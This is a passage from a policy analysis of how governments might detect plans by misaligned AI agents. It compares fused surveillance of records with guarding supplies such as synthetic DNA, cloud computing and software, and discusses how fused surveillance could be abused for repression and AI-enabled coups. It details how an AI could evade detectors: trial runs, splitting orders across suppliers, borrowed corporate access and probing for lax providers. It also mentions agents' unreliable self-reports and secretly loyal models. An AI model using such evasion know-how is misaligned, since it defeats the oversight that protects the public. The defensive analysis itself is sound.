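A weighted score reduces the problem by adding up the evidence from all three domains instead of requiring three flags, so a very suspicious laboratory order can outweigh a clean bank record. Requiring any two flags is a crude version of this, and it still finds 8.6 plans if the AI has adapted only to the bank. A finer score could pick out the most suspicious of the 72,500 customers with two flags.

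But investigators have to choose the weights, and adaptation makes the old ones wrong. When a detector catches 90% of plans, a clean result lowers the odds of a plan by a factor of about 10. If adaptation cuts the catch rate to 30%, that factor falls to about 1.4. Officials who did not know that the AI had adapted would keep treating a clean bank record as strong reassurance.

### Random checks

An AI cannot learn to evade a check that depends on chance. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, show when such checks are the best policy. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms-control research in the 1960s.

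*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains the idea with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay, but the inspections would be expensive and bring in no fines. If they checked nobody, passengers would stop paying. Neither policy is stable, so the inspectors' best choice is to check at random, at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, they would check 5% of passengers. A passenger would then pay the same on average with or without a ticket.

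Munich's actual rate was close to this, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not random enough, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

Random checks could also be used to look for AI plans, but there are two difficulties. First, giving each of the 300 million customers an 8% chance of a thorough check, as at the airport, would mean investigating 24 million of them, and officials would still reach fewer than one of the 10 plans on average. Random checks make more sense within a small group, such as the buyers of a particular dangerous material. Second, even a thorough check may not reveal a plan, because a payment record may show only a payment, whereas a bag search can turn up a weapon.

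The other difficulty is that a penalty deters only those with something to lose. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state obeys a treaty if its chance of escaping detection is low enough, and the threshold depends on what it would gain by cheating and lose if caught. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors must detect more than 90% of violations. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon anyway might have almost nothing to lose. In that case, no realistic rate of inspection would deter it, though inspections could still catch it.

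Random selection can also correct a profile without replacing it. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that screening people in proportion to their suspected risk is no more efficient than screening at random, even if the risk estimates are accurate, because officials repeatedly search the same innocent high-risk people. The best policy screens people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so someone 100 times as likely to be guilty is checked 10 times as often. An agency that remembered whom it had cleared would avoid much of this repetition, so the result applies better to airport queues than to a database.

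### Decoys and changing detectors

A decoy is a fake target that honest people have no reason to touch. If one can be made to work, it largely avoids the base-rate problem, because innocent people almost never set it off.

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment in which 123 professional security testers each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For some testers, the network also contained 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. The researchers warned some testers in both groups that there might be deception. Combining decoys with a warning had the greatest effect on the attackers' behaviour. Encouragingly, this suggests that a decoy need not be secret to be useful. Earlier research had disagreed on this point, and one survey concluded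 that decoys work much better when attackers do not know about them.

The testers were people, who may become wary or frustrated in ways that an AI does not. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, tested decoys against software attackers that learned by trial and error in a simulated network. The attackers' progress depended on the number and placement of the decoys. These attackers were far simpler than today's AI agents.

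In the forum post *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, Ozyrus proposes decoys for escaped AI agents. The decoys would offer services that such an agent would value highly and ordinary businesses would hardly want. Ozyrus argues that the mere possibility of decoys would make agents waste resources on caution, but concedes that a superintelligent AI would probably recognise them. The post offers no data. Decoys would also be harder to use against dispersed plans, which use the same banks and laboratories as everybody else. A decoy laboratory that looked like a normal supplier would attract normal customers, and its operators would have to separate their orders from the AI's.

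Defenders can also change their detectors so that what an AI has learned about them goes out of date. The trial flights in *Carnival Booth* work only if a passenger's rating stays the same until the attack. Frequent changes would make each trial less informative. But an agency would have to test every new version for errors, and it has no confirmed AI plans to use as test cases.

Adapting to a detector can set an AI back even if it avoids detection. An AI that waits for months to avoid looking hurried loses much of its advantage in speed and risks discovery for longer. If there were a 5% chance each month that its developer or a supplier noticed something, the chance of discovery within a year would be 46%. An AI might also settle for a smaller plan. A count of detected plans wouldn't reflect either effect, so the table understates what a detector could achieve against an AI that can be slowed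 down. If the AI has plenty of time, the delay might not change the outcome.

### Secret rules and public scrutiny

An agency could keep its detection rules secret to make adaptation harder, but then nobody outside the agency could tell whether the rules work or whom they single out. If a bank closed a customer's account because of a hidden score, he could hardly challenge the decision.

A safeguard against discrimination may have made CAPS easier to defeat. A presidential commission wanted the US Justice Department to review the system's profile periodically to make sure that it did not select people by race, religion or sex. Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred that the profile therefore stayed the same for long periods, which is what a group making trial flights would need.

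Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, though they accept that some classifiers may need it. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from the defender. According to a UC San Diego news release, researchers bought a surplus Secure 1000 airport body scanner on eBay and tested it. Its makers and government users had evaluated it in secret, but the researchers found that it could not resist attackers who studied it and adapted. They called for public, independent testing.

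Publishing some parts of a detection system does little harm. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can do better by announcing a policy and sticking to it. In his arms-control model with false alarms, a state always has some incentive to cheat unless the inspector commits to a policy, and it obeys the treaty if the inspector credibly announces a suitable one in advance. A government could therefore publish its rate of random checks, the kinds of records it uses and its measured false alarms. It would need to hide only the specific patterns it looks for and the date of the next change. An independent board with security clearance could examine those, as one did with the NSA's telephone records.

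Outside scrutiny also matters because a secret agency would be under little pressure to count the innocent people it had harmed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that more auditing helps only up to a point, after which false accusations do more harm than the extra deterrence does good. An organisation that does not suffer from its own false accusations will prefer few checks and severe penalties, while one that cares about everybody's welfare will prefer many checks and mild penalties.

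### What would have to be true of the AI

How much an AI could adapt depends partly on what it knows. Most research on strategic classification assumes both sides have full information, as *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) points out, and work on incomplete information is more recent. An AI may have read published descriptions of a detector during its training. For this reason, commenters on the forum post about decoys argued over whether to discuss decoys in public at all. But knowing the general method is much less useful than knowing a particular bank's threshold.

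Whether the AI can adapt also depends on how many trials it gets and what it learns from each. An airport passenger finds out at once whether the screening system has picked him. A bank can flag a payment without telling the customer, so an agent whose payment goes through learns little about whether it was flagged. Freezing an account or asking a question reveals the suspicion, so investigators who act on weak suspicions also teach the AI what attracts attention.

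Copies of an AI could share what they learned, which would let it run many more trials than a terrorist group could. But if the copies also shared habits or payment details, one failed trial could expose the rest, and if the detector rated them all equally suspicious, the AI would have no unsuspected copy to send. Investigators could not rely on the agents' own accounts to establish which had happened, because some agents' records in the Hugging Face case were unreliable.

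Researchers could test much of this in the kind of simulated economy described earlier, by telling some agents about the detector and varying how many trials they had and whether copies could communicate. The results would replace the assumed 30% with a measurement and show how much time the agents lost by adapting. However, an agent that recognised the simulation might not adapt as it would in the real economy.

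## Would guarding essential supplies work better than watching everyone?

An AI that learns how a detector works can make its purchases look more ordinary, but it still has to buy what its plan depends on. The main alternative to joining everyone's records relies on this. A government identifies the inputs that a catastrophic plan needs, then controls access to them or repairs the weaknesses the plan would exploit, rather than searching for the plan itself. Suppliers apply the same check to every buyer, so they do not need to know whether an order came from a misaligned AI, a criminal or a careless student.

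Guarding essential supplies is probably the better place to start for plans that need something scarce and physical. It involves far fewer people's records, and an AI cannot defeat it just by looking like a normal customer. But some plans need nothing scarce, and catching a buyer who splits an order among several suppliers still requires comparing the suppliers' records.

### The arithmetic of chokepoints

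Suppose a plan needs *k* guarded inputs, and each guard has an independent probability *p* of stopping it. The plan gets past all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

*chance of stopping the plan = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a plan needs three inputs and the guard on each has an independent 50% chance of stopping it, the guards together stop the plan 87.5% of the time. That is slightly better than a single guard that works 85% of the time.

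A plan fails if any one guard stops it, whereas under the earlier three-flag rule it escaped if any one detector missed it. If an AI completely defeats one guard, the other two still have a 75% chance of stopping it. But any guard can also refuse an innocent customer. In the earlier example, acting on a single flag from any domain produced 8 million false alarms. Such a rule is practical for guards only if each one deals with few customers and can correct its mistakes quickly.

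The 87.5% also depends on assumptions that a capable AI would try to break:

| Change to the example | Chance of stopping the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| One input has an unguarded substitute | 75% |
| Two inputs have unguarded substitutes | 50% |
| Stolen or borrowed access cuts each guard's chance to 20% | 49% |
| There is a 20% chance that one shared weakness defeats all three guards | 70% |
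| The three guards always succeed or fail together | 50% |

Borrowed access may be the easiest of these for an AI agent. The agent in the four-supplier example works for a real company and can use its name, bank account and papers. Shared weaknesses are also plausible, since three suppliers might all use the same firm to verify identities. The formula allows the AI only one attempt at each guard, but a customer refused by one supplier can often go to another.

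### Synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to the customer's sequence. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in biology. It argues that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a few providers and countries dominate the supply of complex genes.

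A synthetic DNA provider, unlike a bank, can examine the product a customer wants. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains that a provider compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

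Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice in the 2000s, after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe the practices that followed as a progression of reactive steps. The latest step came on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy to replace a 2024 framework.

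*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the policy's terms. Once the policy is fully in force in October 2027, recipients of federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order above a minimum length with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. Except for limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

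The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. The small company in the four-supplier example takes no federal money, so the policy would not require its supplier to screen the order. Gammack points out that firms that skip screening may win business from those that pay for it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June 2026, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

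Other gaps would remain even if Congress acted. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a China Science Daily article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States, that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new duties. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, which could narrow the geographical gap without a treaty.

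There is also some disagreement about whether the gene synthesis market is a chokepoint. IFP stresses how concentrated the supply of complex genes is. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls the market competitive and fragmented, and argues that large firms therefore could not easily turn screening rules against smaller rivals. But fragmentation also makes the supply harder to guard, because a buyer has more places to try.

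### How well does DNA screening work?

In October 2025, *Science* published a test of the screening software that suppliers use. Some protein sequences that AI had redesigned got past it in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. It is encouraging that suppliers can repair a known gap so quickly, but this is little evidence about gaps that only an attacker has found.

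Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has championed DNA screening, are more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they warn that many current procedures may be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes. They also say they would give screening a lower priority if technical changes made it less robust than they had hoped.

Their goals for 2030 are for more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of providers screened, 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, and an agent picked a provider at random, the chance of refusal would be 72%. If the agent could try three providers, the chance that all three refused would be only 37%.

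This is why Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", which makes it hard for a buyer to find out which providers would let an order through. Ambiguity helps most if a refusal has consequences for the buyer. Under the new American policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so each attempt could expose the agent. Without such reports, an agent that risks nothing by being refused could keep trying.

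False alarms look manageable. One vendor claims a false positive rate below 2%, according to a list of screening tools kept by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. At that rate, a supplier with 10,000 harmless orders would have fewer than 200 to investigate. The rate could be higher than the bank detector's in the worked example, but the supplier has a much shorter list and can ask each customer about a particular sequence. The figure comes from the vendor's own website, so a buyer of the software would want an independent test.

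### When a buyer splits the order

A supplier that checks each order separately may miss a dangerous purchase that a buyer has split among several companies. Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has this concern, though he otherwise welcomes the new policy. Monrad and colleagues now say that screening gene-length orders is not enough on its own, and they are working on ways to screen shorter fragments.

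Screening shorter fragments would help if each one were recognisable, but if they only look dangerous together, somebody has to compare orders from different suppliers. Advocates of data fusion have a point here, because guarding supplies then poses the same problem as detecting a dispersed plan, on a smaller scale.

But the comparison is still narrow, because it covers one kind of product and its buyers and does not need their bank statements or messages. An independent company that screened orders for several suppliers might connect pieces that no supplier could connect alone. Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry, though for other reasons. Suppliers could also share only partial matches, and cryptographic methods can let a screener check an order without reading it.

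Comparing orders would expose a split purchase only if the orders could be linked to the same buyer. An agent could hide that link by using several companies' names or having different contractors place the orders. Suppliers might then also need delivery addresses or payment details, and each addition would make the system look more like general surveillance. If orders were stored for eight years, investigators could at least reconstruct a split purchase once they had a suspect.

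Monrad and colleagues want to go beyond DNA. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract research organisations, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues are also increasingly optimistic about combining signs of misuse from different parts of the biological supply chain. So some of the strongest supporters of chokepoints now want to share data between those chokepoints. They propose to join warnings from a few specialised suppliers, which is much narrower than joining everyone's records.

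### Identity checks for large cloud customers

Computing looks like another chokepoint, since every AI agent needs it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose guarding AI chips much as governments guard fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features in the chips to confirm their location. Scher notes that only a handful of companies, including TSMC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips.

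But once the chips are in a data centre, anyone with an account can rent them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Three years later the department proposed a rule that would require providers to verify those customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty was based on President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. By the middle of that year the department still had not finalised the rule.

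The government has since concentrated on keeping advanced chips from rival states. In May 2025 the Commerce Department published warning signs to help companies recognise customers who might divert chips or use them to train AI for weapons and military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Neither measure is designed to find an American company whose office AI agent has begun pursuing its own aims.

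An identity check would not find that company's agent either, because the company exists, its papers are genuine and its director would pass. Hendrycks and colleagues list validating customers' identity information among AI's "wicked problems", which have no purely technical fix. An AI that could open accounts in stolen names would make this validation harder.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would cost about $75 a day to run, so checks reserved for large customers would miss it. A thousand copies would cost about $75,000 a day, which ought to attract attention unless the agent spread them over many accounts. Checks on large customers are therefore better suited to stopping an AI from expanding or training a successor than to catching a single agent. The companies that run models could catch smaller users through monitoring, with the limitations already described.

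### Repairing software with AI

A plan that involves breaking into computers needs a flaw to exploit. Repairing the flaw denies it to every attacker at once and doesn't require collecting data about customers, so this chokepoint intrudes on privacy the least of the three.

AI has made software flaws easier to find and fix. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

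Maintainers are also receiving better reports. In 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, false reports written by AI flooded the programmes that reward people for finding software flaws. By 2026, the maintainers of Curl, a common tool for transferring data, were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than they had before AI-written reports began. Project Glasswing now uses AI to search important digital infrastructure for flaws, while restricting who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

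Finding a flaw protects an organisation only after somebody writes a repair and the organisation installs it. A large bank may install it overnight, while a small water company may have nobody to do it. The Medicare breach involved an old government website, the kind of system that owners tend to neglect. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and a published repair may show them where to look.

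Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that an agent might combine several minor, known flaws to achieve what once required a rare and expensive one, so defenders would have to repair the minor flaws as well. They also cite April 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, so hardening may still work on better-defended networks, but the least protected organisations are likely to be the slowest to improve.

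### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known defender of this general approach. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, the speeding up of technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. His argument is partly political, since people who can protect themselves have less need for a central authority that decides who is dangerous.

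That makes defensive acceleration attractive to anyone who fears the watchers as well as the AI. Its weakness is that it takes time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin discussed giving international bodies the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two if very powerful AI arrived soon. This fallback depends on controlling a very powerful chokepoint.

Other researchers assume that some attacks will probably get through. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems people build becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They recommend measures to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy the damage. Gronvall similarly regards DNA screening in biology as necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.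 Such spending would also help in a natural epidemic, so it is worthwhile even if no AI ever makes a dangerous plan.

Resilience matters most when guarding supplies fails, or when nobody knew what to guard. It does not replace guarding them, because a hospital can reduce deaths only after an attack has begun.

### Delay, defend, detect and disrupt

Mittelsteadt and colleagues use a four-part scheme for dealing with AI agents that carry out cyberattacks:

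- **Delay** means slowing the spread of AI tools that could give attackers dangerous capabilities.
- **Defend** means strengthening likely targets and leaving attackers fewer ways in.
- **Detect** means identifying hostile agents and learning how common they are.
- **Disrupt** means raising attackers' costs and putting their agents out of action.

Guarding supplies and repairing software belong mainly to the first two parts, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prioritise detection. This is because defenders cannot shut down an agent's servers before finding them, and policymakers have almost no data on how much autonomous hacking already occurs. They also cite modelling by Andrew Lohn in which modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

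The chokepoint model shows why if we let the agent retry. Suppose each of three guards stops half of all attempts, but the agent can try again as often as it likes. Without detection, it will eventually get past all three. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that somebody identifies the agent and shuts it down, its chance of getting past all three is 75%. With a 30% chance of detection per failed attempt, its chance of success falls to 46%, and with a 50% chance of detection, it falls to 30%.

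There is a strong argument for detecting plans at the points where supplies and systems are guarded, because a DNA supplier that reports a refused order, or a network operator that investigates a failed intrusion, starts with a suspicious event instead of a search through everyone's records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues' case for detection therefore supports sharing alerts more than joining bank, laboratory and communications records.

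### Harms that need no scarce supply

Some harmful plans have no obvious chokepoint. An agent that manipulates officials may need only an email account and time. In Bollinger and colleagues' defence ministry example, the organisation gives the agent the access it later misuses. Other plans might use supplies so common that guarding them would mean checking most of the economy.

The most serious objection to relying on chokepoints alone is that experts choose which supplies to guard based on the attacks they have imagined, and a highly capable AI might find a route that none of them considered.

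But joined records would not necessarily fill the gap, because analysts cannot write a search pattern for a route nobody has imagined. If the plan consists of persuasive messages, analysts would have to search private conversations, and the messages might look like ordinary advice. Joining records could therefore help most where there are no chokepoints to guard, but those are often the cases where plans are hardest to detect.

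Chokepoints can also be abused. A government that controls access to computing could deny it to a newspaper or a rival party, and whoever authorises jobs on DNA synthesisers has some control over which research goes ahead. These powers are dangerous, but they are limited to particular supplies, and people would usually know they had been refused, whereas someone whose records an official searches in secret may never find out.

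| | Guarding essential supplies | Joining everyone's records |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Plans that need a guarded supply or an unrepaired flaw, whoever is behind them | Potentially any plan that leaves records, if analysts can recognise its pattern |
| False alarms | At most 200 per 10,000 harmless DNA orders on one vendor's claim; suppliers can question the customer | From 219 to 8 million innocent customers in the worked example, depending on the rule |
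| Adaptation | The AI must find a substitute, a careless supplier or borrowed access | The AI can try to look ordinary; under a three-flag rule, fooling one detector is enough |
| Cost | Suppliers pay for checks and delays; owners of old software face a long programme of repairs | Unknown; the NSA's much narrower telephone-records system cost about $100 million over four years |
| Intrusion | Falls mainly on buyers of a few goods and services; software repair needs no customer data | Falls on nearly everyone, including people who never buy anything dangerous |
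| Danger if captured | Officials could deny supplies to opponents or favoured firms' competitors | Officials could trace opponents' contacts, movements and finances in secret |

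## How could a fused surveillance system be used to take or keep power?

A government that could search everyone's records for an AI's plan could also use them to find its opponents. The software would need little change. An analyst who can search for new companies that rented computing power and then ordered laboratory work can just as easily search for people who donated to an opposition party and travelled to the capital on the day of a march.

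There is good evidence that governments, including a democratic one, have used surveillance to harm and intimidate opponents. It is less certain that joined records could help someone take power, or keep it when they would normally have been removed. The most alarming version of this claim depends on AI that can replace soldiers and civil servants.

### Finding opponents and their contacts

Opponents are much easier to find than AI plans because there are more of them. The bank detector in the earlier example flagged 300,000 innocent customers for every plan. Suppose an equally accurate detector screened 300 million people for support of a protest movement, and 1% of them supported it. It would flag 2.7 million supporters and about 2.7 million other people, so about half the list would be correct. A system justified as a way to find AI plans could therefore fail to do that and still work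 well as a tool of repression.

A repressive government can also tolerate more mistakes. Police who want to weaken a movement lose little by questioning the wrong person, and they may frighten him away from politics. A movement cannot hide as easily as an AI agent, because it has to recruit strangers and announce its meetings. Its leaders are usually known, so police can start with them and follow their calls and payments to organisers who have not yet appeared in public.

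Police already use joined data on this scale in Xinjiang, a region of western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform draws on facial-recognition cameras, devices that pick up wifi signals, checkpoints, banking records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what the platform flagged as suspicious. The organisation obtained a copy of the app that connected officials to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. Officials used the app to record details as small as the colour of a person's car, and the platform linked these to a national identity number. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The platform flagged people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone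 else or left their home area without permission. Officers also received instructions through the app to investigate the relatives of anyone who had a new phone number or foreign links.

Few of these signs are clearly connected to terrorism, the official justification for the surveillance. Some resemble signs an agency might use to look for a misaligned AI. Unusually high electricity use, for example, could come from an AI running on private hardware.

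Human Rights Watch had earlier reported that the authorities detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps. By credible estimates, the camps held up to one million people. But the researchers had no password for the app and did not connect to the platform's servers, so their analysis shows what the authorities told officials to collect and investigate, but not how many people the platform flagged or how much it added to what police could have done with checkpoints and informers alone.

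### Selective prosecution and blackmail

A government can also use joined records against an opponent it has already identified. Most people have broken some rule about tax, permits, benefits or driving, and a government with access to many kinds of records can check many rules at once. If someone had an independent 5% chance of having broken each of 20 rules, he would have a 64% chance of having broken at least one.

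Staff shortages have limited this kind of search. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour could let a leader use those powers against chosen opponents. Every charge might be accurate, which would make the abuse hard to prove in court. The defendant would have to show that officials had ignored the same offence by the government's friends, and the evidence would be in the government's search logs.

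Some opponents have broken no law but have something to hide, such as an affair, a debt or an illness. A joined system could find it without anyone following them.

American officials did both of these things without modern databases. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, civil-rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the programmes in 1975 and 1976 and found that the FBI had approved more than 2,000 actions. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, contacted employers to get people fired, and spread false rumours that activists were informers.

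In a related campaign, the FBI tried to destroy Martin Luther King. It first listened to his calls because it suspected he had communist advisers, and later bugged his hotel rooms. In November 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The surveillance had begun on national security grounds, but it produced unrelated material about his private life.

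The Church committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) also describes selective enforcement. The Internal Revenue Service kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973 and opened some tax investigations for political reasons.

COINTELPRO shows that elected governments and independent courts do not prevent this kind of abuse, at least while it remains secret. The FBI damaged particular people and movements, but it did not make King give up, end American democracy, or gain irreversible control. It also needed agents to write each letter and listen to each tape, whereas AI could do much of that work for thousands of targets.

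### Deterring lawful dissent

People may stop reading, meeting or protesting because they think somebody could be watching, even if nobody is. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because people who stay at home leave no record of why.

In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tested whether news of government surveillance deterred people from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He counted views of 48 terrorism-related articles, such as those on al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He then compared the trends before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. Views fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the longer-term trend turned from rising to falling. Other groups of articles did not show the same pattern.

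This result is less secure than it looks because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 sent many people to articles about terrorism, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. The public counts that Penney used also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, and readers were moving to it during those years. Comparing the articles with others helps correct for the missing mobile readers, but not much for the effect of the bombing. Reading about car bombs is also different from joining an opposition party. The study is reasonable evidence that publicity about surveillance affects what some people read, but a weak basis for estimating how much.

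East Germany had a far more intrusive system. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied whether the effects of this surveillance lasted after reunification. Because the Stasi may have sent more spies to places that were already discontented, they compared areas on either side of administrative borders, where conditions should be similar but the number of spies differed. They also used administrative features of the Stasi to isolate differences in spying that local conditions did not cause.

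Areas of East Germany with more Stasi informers had persistently lower trust after reunification, both between people and in institutions. They also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. Low trust can help a government keep power because strangers have to rely on one another to organise against it. But the Stasi recruited people's colleagues and friends, and discovering that a friend was an informer could well damage trust more than learning that a computer had read one's bank statements. Joined databases might therefore do less lasting damage to trust, though nobody has measured this.

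The most direct evidence that AI can reduce protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They first found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

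It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so places with more of it might have more protests even if it is effective. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in an area join in. They tested whether weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition.

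| What local authorities had bought | Effect on unrest in weather that favours it |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more police facial-recognition AI | Reduced by about a quarter |
| One standard deviation more police AI and surveillance cameras combined | Reduced by about half |
| Cameras alone | No effective suppression |
| AI for public bodies other than the police | No significant reduction |

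The result for cameras is especially relevant to data fusion. Cameras already recorded people's faces in public, but they suppressed unrest only where police also had software to match the faces to names. The danger came from connecting the data, which advocates of searching for AI plans also want to do.

Nobody controlled the weather, but the police chose where to buy AI, so the areas that bought it may have differed from others in other ways. In two of the four versions of the main test, the one-quarter reduction met only a weak standard of statistical significance. The study also measures unrest through news reports, and it cannot separate people who stayed home from people the police had already arrested. Beraja and colleagues caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

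They also found that these purchases help pay for better tools. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. Such companies were also about three times as likely to begin exporting, so other governments can benefit from technology that one government paid for to control its own population.

### Replacing officials who might refuse

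All the systems described so far needed many people. The Stasi had about one employee for every 180 residents, and any of them could work slowly, warn a target or talk to a journalist. Rulers have always depended on such people, who have sometimes stopped them from going further by refusing to cooperate. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon himself resigned the following August.

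Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, so he would no longer need to persuade anyone. In a fused surveillance system, AI could choose the targets, read their messages, prepare the charges and draft the threats. Officials who would have refused to help would not be asked, and might not know the operation existed.

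The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Rulers depend on people who can refuse | Historical cases, including Richardson's resignation and soldiers who would not join coups |
| AI could do those people's work | A forecast; the AI would have to surpass top human experts, far beyond the systems of 2025 |
| Leaders would obtain AI that is loyal to them | Reasoning about their incentives, with invented scenarios |
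| Developers could make AI secretly loyal to one person | Experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their aims, though the deception was basic and easy to discover |
| A leader with such AI could seize power | Inference; over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 show that coups happen, but none of them used AI |

Invented scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are not evidence that a coup is likely. In one, a head of state gains sole access to the most capable AI, uses it to watch the population and prosecute opponents, and then dissolves the legislature. Each step is possible, but the plan works only if courts, generals, rival companies and the public each fail in turn to stop it.

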